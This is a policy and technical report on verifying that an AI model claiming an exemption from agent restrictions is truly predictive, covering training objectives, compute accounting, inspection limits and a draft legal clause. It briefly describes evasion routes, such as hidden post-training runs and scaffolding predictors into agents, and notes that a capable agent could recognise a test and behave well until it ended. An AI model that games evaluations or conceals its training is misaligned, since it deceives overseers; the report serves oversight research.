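# Verifying that an exempted AI system is non-agentic: checking its training and its deployment

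## The exemption and the claims that must be checked

Several proposals in AI governance would restrict the development of AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. Some of the researchers behind these proposals still want large models that only predict, for instance by giving the probability that a statement is true. A law or treaty could allow this by exempting predictive models from the restriction. An inspectorate, whether a national regulator or the staff of a treaty organisation, would then have to check that a developer who claims the exemption is entitled to it. In this report, the exempt run is the training run that the inspectorate allows under the exemption, and the exempt model is the model that run produces.

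### How a model becomes an agent

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The text already exists, and the model's outputs don't change it. A training goal that rewards assigning high probability to data the model did not influence is called a predictive objective.

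In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. Each recorded attempt, called a rollout, receives a score, called a reward, based for example on whether the model's program passed its tests or whether a human rater liked its answer. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Neither stage gives the model a way to act in the world. Developers add one by writing a scaffold, which is ordinary software that turns the model's answers into actions. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, carries out the action the model names, adds the result to the description, and calls the model again.

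A pure predictor can be used in the same loop. Suppose a model only answers questions of the form "if someone takes this action, how likely is that outcome?" A short program can ask this about each available action, carry out the action with the highest predicted probability of the outcome, and repeat. The program and the model together are an agent by the definition above, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

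### Scientist AI

The most developed candidate for an exemption is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to building ever more capable agents, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. In the ingest stage, software rewrites raw sources as statements and separates established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what somebody claimed. In the predict stage, developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how probable any statement is given those data. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" has a probability of 0.05. The training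 must be what LawZero calls consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of deploying the predictions never influence the updates. In the deploy stage, a scaffold adds a guardrail that has the Predictor estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of some listed harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

This is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify the ingest stage only as a set of requirements, so an inspectorate has no reference implementation to compare a declared run with. Their safety argument covers only goals arising inside the Predictor, and they note that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". One of the three main uses in the 2025 proposal is to check the actions of AI agents before they take them. A rule that forbade any contact between an exempt model and an agent would therefore forbid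 one of the model's intended uses.

An exemption worded around a predictive training objective would cover not only Scientist AI but also ordinary language models that have only been pretrained, since pretraining has a predictive objective. LawZero's researchers regard such models as suspect, because a network that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

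### Who proposes to restrict what

In the proposal closest to a ban on agents, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Bengio and three co-authors argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are systems designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long horizon. A model that only predicts falls outside this rule, so it needs no exemption clause. The inspectorate would still have the same job, because a developer could describe a planning agent as a predictor.

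The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates an international halt, has drafted a treaty that restricts training runs by size, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any post-training run (further training of an existing model, such as RL) above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The draft gives predictors no special treatment, but the treaty's executive council could authorise carveouts by a two-thirds vote, including for runs that would otherwise be banned. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. The council could exempt predictors in the same way.

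The AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasting, recommends Plan A, the deal at the centre of its *AI 2040*. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and companies in several countries would then scale up slowly while opening their research to one another. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. The parties would see each other's research first, then agree on bans when something worried them. The plan doesn't set predictors apart in advance, but negotiators could permit them if they found them reassuring.

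Members of the same group have written a version for one country, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It gives the US government four options: a pause, minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety work, a limit on which models may automate AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. None of these options treats training runs differently according to their objective.

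No regime of these kinds is in force. The heads of the largest US AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. It appears to be completely voluntary, with no mention of penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was still urging governments in December to try to negotiate a treaty.

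### Why an exemption is harder to verify than a halt

Suppose a developer declares an exempt run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, though real workloads never reach that maximum. At 40% utilisation, or 40% of the maximum speed, the cluster performs 4×10^19 operations per second and needs 1.25×10^7 seconds (about 145 days), or roughly 350 million chip-hours. By a standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the run could train a model of 2 trillion weights on about 42 trillion tokens. It is 500 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

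Under a halt, the inspectorate would have to establish that this cluster does no large-scale training, and it could do much of this without reading code or understanding the computation. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify international agreements includes sorting workloads by power draw and network traffic, and limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. The bandwidth limit is crude but useful, because chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, a full update is a terabyte. If inspectors capped each rack of chips at 10 megabytes per second, sending one such update would take 28 hours. Text sent to users is tiny by comparison, so most of it would still get through. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so a cap would slow training but not strictly prevent it.

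A halt also has a fallback if the technical tools for verifying it are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise but surveyed the field in November, judges that they are not ready for deployment. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, which would be very expensive but would work.

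The exemption takes most of this away. For 145 days the cluster is supposed to draw the power of a training run, exchange updates at full speed and write out new copies of its weights. The permitted run differs from a forbidden one in which data went in and what the training rewarded, and an inspector at the cluster can see neither. The inspectorate therefore needs the code and the data, which are among the things a developer most wants to keep secret, or some way of testing claims about them. It also can no longer fall back on switching off the cluster, since that would cancel the exemption.

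The exemption creates two further burdens. The halt still applies to everyone else and to the exempt developer's other chips, so the inspectorate has to oversee the exemption as well as do all the work of a halt. A successful exempt run also produces a new, very capable model that someone has to guard.

Unlike a developer who breaks a halt and hides it, a developer who wants an exemption has to apply, so the inspectorate can make approval conditional on records, access and a particular way of building the data centre. MIRI's draft already has a similar provision for the training runs it would allow, under which inadequate access to the data is sufficient grounds for refusal. Such conditions rightly put the burden of proof on the developer, but they don't establish how the developer could prove its claims.

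### The dispute over verifying inference first

Verification specialists disagree about how much effort to spend on that method now. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which aims to show that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, from training verification, which aims to show that a training run complied with agreed restrictions. Lui considers training verification arguably more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

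AI 2040 puts inference-only verification first and verified training afterwards. The case for that order is mostly about time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

 puts numbers on it. Among the measures it considers are wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase new copies of the weights before anyone could upload them in full, and recomputing outputs to catch hidden data. Any one of the measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and getting around them would take at least a year. Verification could mature in the meantime. The estimate assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up the search for a workaround, which is a lot to assume in an agreement about AI.

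Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful but objects to devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. This objection matters a good deal for a predictor exemption, because under an inference-only regime the 145-day run is a violation from its first hour, whatever its objective. Nobody could build a new exempt model until training verification worked, and if work on training verification stalls, the exemption will have no practical effect.

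The inference tools would still help somewhat in verifying the exemption, because a data centre that can show it only runs permitted models has also shown that it is not training the exempt model further. But the tools would not detect agents. A scaffold that calls a permitted model a thousand times to pursue a goal would pass the check, because it only runs inference.

### Five claims

A developer who says "this model is exempt" is making five separate claims:

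1. The declared code and data produced the model. Running the one on the other for 145 days gives these weights, and the developer has not swapped in a model with a different history.
2. That code and data are permitted. An honest, perfectly documented run can still break the rule, for example if the data include the model's own outputs, selected by score.
3. No other large run took place, on the declared chips or on any others.
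4. Nobody trained the weights further after the declared run ended.
5. Deployment stays non-agentic: neither the developer nor a customer builds the model into a forbidden agent.

Proving one of these claims does not establish the others. A developer can prove a model's origin beyond doubt while training a second model in another building, and even a flawless predictor can be made part of an agent the day after its inspection.

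They also differ greatly in scale. The declared run takes 145 days, but the same cluster at the same utilisation would perform 10^23 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for post-training, in 42 minutes. RL tends to use chips less efficiently, and at a tenth of the efficiency it would take seven hours. Because 10^23 FLOP is only 0.02% of the declared run's 5×10^26, an inspectorate that accounted for 99.9% of the declared total could still miss five post-training runs of that size. Building a scaffold takes no training compute.

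The claims also differ in how long they need checking. The inspectorate can examine the model's origin, training code and data after the training run ends, and end that check if it is satisfied. But further training and agentic use remain possible as long as anyone holds a copy of the weights.

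## Where predictive training ends and reinforcement learning begins

The obvious place to check whether a run was predictive is its loss function, the formula that turns each batch of data into a number for the training software to reduce. Pretraining uses the next-token loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. The term $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so the loss is low when the model assigned high probability to the actual text. At each step the software computes the gradient, $\nabla$, which lists how fast the loss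 changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

RL aims at a high average reward instead. The model receives a task $x$ and samples a rollout $y$, which earns a reward $R(y)$. The software then moves the weights uphill along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

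$J$ is the average reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}$ means an average over rollouts sampled from the model itself. The term $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the rollout's tokens, which is the next-token loss on that rollout with the sign reversed. RL multiplies the gradient of this term by a score.

### Training on successes only

Suppose a developer samples $N$ rollouts, gives each a reward of 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and finds that $K$ of them pass. The failures drop out of the policy gradient because their reward is zero:

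$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_i)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{pass}} \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; -\frac{K}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}$$

$L_{\text{kept}}$ is the average next-token loss on the rollouts that passed. A second developer, who deletes the failures and trains on the rest by ordinary prediction, therefore moves the weights in the same direction that RL would. The step length differs by the factor $K/N$, which the developer can correct for with the learning rate. The directions match exactly for one step. After that, the kept rollouts come from a slightly outdated model, but the developer can sample new ones.

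Suppose a model chooses between three patches for a bug. It picks A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3, and only A passes the tests. Its weights are three numbers, one per patch, which it turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of $\log p(A)$ is then (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). Ten rollouts give two As, five Bs and three Cs. RL averages over all ten, though the eight failures contribute nothing, and gets (0.16, −0.10, −0.06). A developer who trains on only the two As gets (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), which has the same direction and is five times as long. With a learning rate of 5 for RL and 1 for filtering, both models then pick A 46% of the time. Two more rounds of sampling, filtering and training raise this to 66% and then 76%.

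If the developer skips the filter and trains on all ten outputs, the contributions of the As, Bs and Cs cancel exactly and the weights don't change. So training a model on its own unselected outputs does not, on average, make it more likely to pass the tests. Any improvement comes from the filter, which the developer applies before computing the loss.

Reinforcement learning can be treated as a form of supervised learning, as Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) argue in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. Supervised learning can also be treated as reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the next-token loss as a policy gradient for an episode one token long, in which the model's action is to choose a token. If the token matches the text, the reward is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token.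 Otherwise the reward is zero. A rule against everything mathematically equivalent to a policy gradient would therefore forbid pretraining.

The loss function alone can't settle the matter, then. A formula in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows what else an inspector would need to know:

$$J = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The sum runs over the sequences $\tau$ with positive reward. $\mu(\tau)$ is how often each sequence occurs in the data, and $R(\tau)$ is the weight it receives. In ordinary supervised training, $\mu$ is fixed independently of the model and every weight is 1. In filtered self-training, the model generates the data, so $\mu$ depends on the model, and $R$ depends on the outcome. The inspectorate therefore has to find out where the data came from and whether anyone selected or weighted the samples by outcome.

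### Hard cases

Developers often curate successes from somebody else's attempts rather than the model's own. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as maximising a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse. The bound takes one line. If $\mu$ generated the attempts, then, because $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$,

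$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta}{\mu} R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[R\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta}{\mu}\right)\right]$$

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R \log p_\theta]$, which is ordinary prediction of the successful attempts. The two sides are equal when the model matches the source of the attempts, and the gap between them grows as the model moves away from that source.

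This result also holds when humans wrote the attempts. A developer who downloads human-written programs and keeps those that pass their tests is optimizing the same bound. Nearly every developer filters pretraining text somehow, and it would be absurd to call all such filtering RL. But the supply of human programs is fixed, whereas a model that produces its own attempts can repeat the cycle indefinitely and move well beyond its starting point. Filtering a model's own outputs should therefore disqualify a run outright, while filtering human text calls for judgement about what the filter selects for.

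An exemption that banned explicit RL but overlooked filtering would leave a large loophole. In *Agent Q* (2024), a study of web agents, filtered fine-tuning served as a baseline and mostly did worse than full RL. But Qin and Springenberg narrow the gap with a small change that reweights the examples, and they report results competitive with more advanced RL algorithms, including 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

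A ban on self-generated data does not cover distillation from an agent, because the new model learns from another model's rollouts. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists this as one of the two main ways to build their fine-tuning data. A strong model such as GPT-5 solves tasks, and the developer trains a weaker model on the correct solutions. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces. Each training example holds an instruction, the recent history, the current screen, and the reasoning and action to reproduce. The loss is the next-token loss given above, so the training code can look ordinary. Yet this stage produces a working initial policy before any RL begins.

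The question of who generated the data therefore has to cover every AI agent, including those the developer doesn't own. Much of the selection may have happened years earlier in another company's RL run, and the logs of the declared run would not show it. When checking the declared run, an inspector would also have to look for evidence of that selection in the data.

Sequence models trained on reward-labelled trajectories, often called decision transformers, are harder to classify. Suppose the developer of the bug-fixing model keeps all ten patches, writes the score in front of each, and trains by ordinary prediction. Every patch that follows the label "score 1" is an A, so a well-trained model asked to continue from that label will pick A almost every time. Training predicts all the data faithfully and discards none of it, and the user selects for high scores later by prompting for them.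 If other agents or people made the patches, this is predictive training in a fairly strict sense, yet it yields something very close to a policy. The deployment rules have to cover this case, and outcome labels in the data are a good reason to examine a system more closely.

*Q-SFT* looks similar but is easier to judge. It recasts Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the future reward of each action, as modified supervised fine-tuning in which token probabilities represent those estimates. Because the probabilities then encode future reward instead of predicting the data, the run should fail verification.

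The last case uses RL to improve prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason on competition mathematics texts. At each chosen position, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what came next. A guess received a reward of 1 if it matched the text and 0 otherwise. Accuracy at predicting the next token was 45.1% on the easiest of three test sets, up from 41.6% for the original model predicting directly, and 23.8% on the hardest, up from 20.4%.

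Rewarding a model for matching fixed text is a poor way to train probabilities, even though the setup resembles predictive training in that the model can't influence the text. If the next token in some context is A, B or C with frequencies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a model that always guesses B gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that guesses at the true frequencies gets 0.38. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. *RLP* (2025) avoids the problem by rewarding the model for how much reasoning first increases the log-probability of the true next token.

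Both methods still sample the model's own reasoning and reinforce what works, so a plain ban on RL would prohibit them. That may be right, because the pretraining carried over to ordinary tasks. After further RL on questions with checkable answers, Dong and colleagues' model reached 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same RL. But a rule concerned with effects on the world would give little reason to prohibit these methods, because the reward depends only on text that already exists.

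### LawZero's requirement

Bengio and colleagues distinguish predictive training from reinforcement learning by what the reward depends on. Their July 2026 paper states consequence-invariance in two forms. In one, Requirement 3.36, the objective, the rule for updating weights and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep may not favour or disfavour a Predictor because of the real, forecast or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

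Requirement 5.4 is a mathematical version of this. Relabelling the possible futures, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, gives every Predictor a relabelled twin. If the relabelling doesn't change the past or the prior probability of anything, training must treat the two alike. In one of the paper's examples, published forecasts can nudge a number that wanders along a line. A Predictor whose forecasts steer the number towards +5 has a twin that steers it towards −5, and training may not prefer either. As the paper points out, the requirement doesn't exclude a Predictor that steers the number towards zero, because that Predictor is its own twin.

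An inspector could check much of Requirement 3.36 by reading code and records. Requirement 5.4 needs a proof about the declared objective, and Bengio and colleagues concede that compliance is hard to certify from a model's behaviour. They argue informally that an objective rewarding preferred outcomes violates both, but leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing a checkpoint by its errors after deployment. It also rules out a less obvious route described in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025). A model could anticipate how its biased predictions would change the world, for example by getting it more computing power, and so reduce its future errors. Training must not reward this even if the model never interacts with the world.

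Developers are allowed to train the Predictor to estimate what would happen if someone took an action, or if the Predictor itself gave a particular answer. They may also record what happens after they deploy one model and add those records to the next model's training data. This reuse needs monitoring because repeated runs could form a slow feedback loop, in which each model learns from a world that its predecessor influenced.

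This test classifies the hard cases differently than a ban on RL would. RL on existing text seems to meet Requirement 3.36, although Dong and colleagues' matching reward would fail a separate requirement that the objective's only minimum be the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities justified by the prior and the data. Rewarding patches for passing tests looks like a violation, but a developer could object that running code in a sandbox isn't deployment. Distillation from an agent can technically satisfy Requirement 3.36, because nothing in the new run responds to consequences. For that case, LawZero relies on two other conditions, neutral data and a format that attributes every claim to its source. An exemption that copied only Requirement 3.36 would let distilled agents through.

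#### What the safety bound assumes

The requirement matters to LawZero because it supports a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step } t) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into bands of similar loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a trillion Predictors in any band were dangerous and training could multiply this share by at most a thousand, the bound would be one in a billion.

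Those numbers are illustrative, and nobody has real ones. The proof takes a few lines because the paper assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, and that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the probability of them all happening would be $10^{-20000}$. But real errors are often correlated, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

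The wider safety argument also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to produce a harmful effect, and that a perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough. The Predictor must start from random weights, not from an existing language model. An inspectorate could therefore find that a run followed the training rule perfectly and still get no assurance from the bound. Following the rule supports the case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, but the other assumptions need separate evidence.

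### Would Scientist AI pass a ban on RL?

Scientist AI has a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help answer a question, such as possible causes or the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true and averages over several sets of them. LawZero hasn't chosen the algorithm for training the Explainer, but an obvious candidate is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which Bengio helped invent. The July paper cites a GFlowNet system as an early implementation of its approach.

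A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. If three explanations have rewards of 2, 5 and 3, it should propose them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. Standard RL would learn to propose the middle one always. That sounds like a clean distinction, but it disappears once the RL objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are. Take $\log R(y)$ as the reward and add the entropy of the model's distribution:

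$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log R(y) - \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, R/Z\right)$$

$Z$ is the sum of all the rewards, here 10, and KL measures the difference between two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. The maximum is therefore at exactly 20%, 50% and 30%.

Researchers had known this since 2021 for objects that can be built in only one way, such as text written from left to right. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023), Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues extended it to objects that can be built in many orders by adding suitable rewards for intermediate steps. They also showed that a standard GFlowNet loss, applied to the model's own samples, has on average the same gradient as a policy-gradient method, up to a constant factor. In their experiments, an existing RL algorithm trained GFlowNets about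 as well as specialised methods, and sometimes better. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) later linked GFlowNets to RL without the entropy bonus.

An Explainer trained this way would fail a plain ban on RL, because it generates its own samples and training favours those that score well. LawZero would argue that the score measures how well an explanation accounts for fixed data, so training introduces no preference about the future. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Scientist AI* and say that this component, which they call the generator, needn't meet the same safety standard as the part that estimates probabilities. They add that it may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because a neutral estimator will judge them.

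This is a reasonable design principle, but it makes inspection harder. In the July paper, "the Predictor" can mean the full system, including the averaging over the Explainer's proposals. A biased Explainer could therefore influence an answer through the statements it proposes, even if the estimator assessed each one without bias. An exemption meant to cover Scientist AI can't ban RL outright, because it has to permit RL-like training for a named component with a reward computed only from fixed data. The inspectorate then has to check that reward.

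### Goals learned from human text

One objection to all of this is that prediction alone can teach a model to pursue goals. People write to persuade, bargain and get things done, and a model has to learn how they do it to predict their writing well. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model isn't goal-directed as a predictor of its corpus. But when software samples text from it, especially after a prompt that sets a goal, the result often behaves like an agent because the people it imitates are agents. The objection applies to any ordinary pretraining run, even if its records show no reinforcement learning.

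LawZero's reply relies on the ingest stage, which turns, for example, a web page's claim that the Earth is flat into a record that somebody made the claim. When the Predictor explains this record, it must assign a separate probability to the statement that the Earth is flat. The ingest stage likewise turns expressions of desire into evidence about the people who wrote them. Users then ask the Predictor what is true rather than what a person would write next.

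The reply depends on the model distinguishing what is true from what people assert, even in subjects where nearly all the evidence consists of assertions. Bengio and colleagues present this as a premise to test, supported by arguments but no experiments. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio answered that the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift from the normal meaning of their words. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out.

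Even if the separation works, the model still contains knowledge of how agents behave. Bengio and colleagues count it as an advantage that one could in principle recover ordinary next-token prediction from a Scientist AI by asking it how likely each continuation of a text is. A scaffold could use those answers to write what a determined human would write. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict public users to factual questions and bar questions about what an agent would do, but a developer who holds the weights could ignore these limits.

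## Writing the rule so that an inspector can apply it

Lawmakers could define the exempt class by how a developer trained the model, what the finished model can do, what it can reach and control, or what its developer says it is for. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for the largest AI models, contains a good test for choosing among these definitions. Every year a state department must review the law's own definitions and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

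None of the laws and official guidance discussed below treats predictive training differently from RL. Some of their wording is still worth borrowing.

### Four kinds of definition

If the rule defines systems by how they were trained, the inspector needs the code, the data and a record of how the weights changed. Cohen and co-authors' definition of long-term planning agents is mostly of this kind, because it covers algorithms "designed to" produce and rank plans. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen proposed writing the definition into law, with training compute as a crude proxy for capability. Models that purely imitate humans would get "a pass", because Cohen expects that improving an imitator would only make it more like a human. This is the closest any of these texts comes to exempting predictors, but an inspector applying "designed to" would have to guess what the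 designers intended.

A process definition also covers many harmless systems. Cohen counts today's chatbots as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", if their developers used any RL from human feedback, and accepts that the rule would produce false positives. The definition also misses every agent that somebody builds by putting a scaffold around a predictor. Cohen thinks retraining could plausibly unlock superhuman abilities in an imitator, so the exemption would have to lapse when anyone changed the weights.

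A definition by capability or behaviour requires tests on the finished model, so the developer would learn whether the model was exempt only after using 350 million chip-hours on it. Good predictors would also do well on many tests of planning, since they can identify which plan will probably work. Inspectors would need a reliable measure of goal-directedness to distinguish them from agents. Cohen objects that such tests would also miss some agents, because a sufficiently capable one could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

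Legislators have mostly used compute as a proxy for capability instead. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions self-supervision, the kind of training used in pretraining, but only as an included case, so a model trained by RL can qualify too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test: more than 10^23 FLOP of training, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained on web text with 10^24 FLOP is probably covered, but one trained with the same compute to play chess or video games isn't, even though developers commonly train such models by RL. This makes sense for an Act concerned with generality, but a predictor exemption would treat the two models in nearly the opposite way.

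California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mentions RL only to include RL compute, like fine-tuning compute, in that total. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The declared run of 5×10^26 FLOP is five times both thresholds, regardless of how much of it was RL.

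If the rule defines an agent by its connections, the inspector examines the tools, permissions and accounts around the model. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier California bill treated fine-tuning a model, giving it tools, or combining it with other software as a "post-training modification". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but reports broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect it. A model's level of autonomy and tool use can decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also concentrates on the working system. Its ten principles for managing agents include least privilege (giving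 an agent no more access than it needs), traceable identity and interruptibility, and none of the ten is about the training objective.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting something easier to count, the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a human stepping in. In the simplest version, regulators may treat sequences of up to T actions as low-risk once they know that sequences of up to T−1 actions have very low risk. Osogami prefers this to a limit on compute because much of an agent's reasoning happens after training, when one run can reuse another's stored results and several parties can run the same agent in parallel. The proposal depends on what counts as an action and what counts as a human stepping in. If any approval counted, a person who approved everything without reading it would reset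 the count each time.

Rules based on a system's connections catch both harmless predictors that use a search engine and Scientist AI's guardrail, but miss an RL-trained model that nobody has connected to anything yet. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) compares such a system to an employee who has full administrator access but by policy performs only routine tasks. An observer can learn little about what the account would allow from what the employee does or what the policy permits.

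A definition based on intended purpose is the easiest to apply, because the inspector only has to read documents. The EU AI Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending them. This is a sensible way to handle vague paperwork, but the rule still catches honest developers who describe a harmless predictor too broadly and misses anyone who describes an agent narrowly enough.

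The exemption probably needs all four, each for a different job. Training process should decide whether a model qualifies, since it is the only one that distinguishes a predictor from an agent before deployment. Connections should govern what customers may do with the model afterwards. Test results can trigger an investigation, and a stated purpose can bind the developer who wrote it. Even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly, the rule might not reduce the risk that motivated it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats that as a separate problem that verification can't solve.

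### A model clause

A clause built on training process might read:

> A model is exempt if its developer shows that:
>
> 1. training began from random weights or from another exempt model;
> 2. every change to the weights came from a declared loss that measures how well the model predicts recorded data;
> 3. no score of how well an AI system's output performed a task or satisfied a judge affected the weights, whether through the loss, the weighting or selection of data, or the choice of checkpoint;
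> 4. the loss did not reward the model for predicting what an AI agent wrote or did, apart from traces that remain after an approved screening;
> 5. nobody has changed the weights since the declared run, except under a new declaration that meets the same conditions.
>
> Allowances elsewhere in this law for small training runs do not apply to exempt models.

Condition 3 is broad because training on examples filtered for success can move the weights in the same direction as RL. It would still let a developer filter web text for spam or duplicates, since those filters don't score how well anyone performed a task. Condition 4 takes up an idea from the New York State Senate's original RAISE bill, which defined "knowledge distillation" by whose output a developer trains on. That is the right test here, but the bill applied it only where a larger model teaches a smaller one. The legislature later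 dropped the definition when it repealed and replaced the article containing it.

The final sentence prevents a gap in MIRI's draft treaty. The text on the If Anyone Builds It site leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP without any oversight. For the 2-trillion-weight model in the running example, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, or 1.6×10^13 operations per token in all. A run of 10^22 FLOP would therefore cover about 1.25 million rollouts of 500 tokens each, which could be a substantial RL stage.

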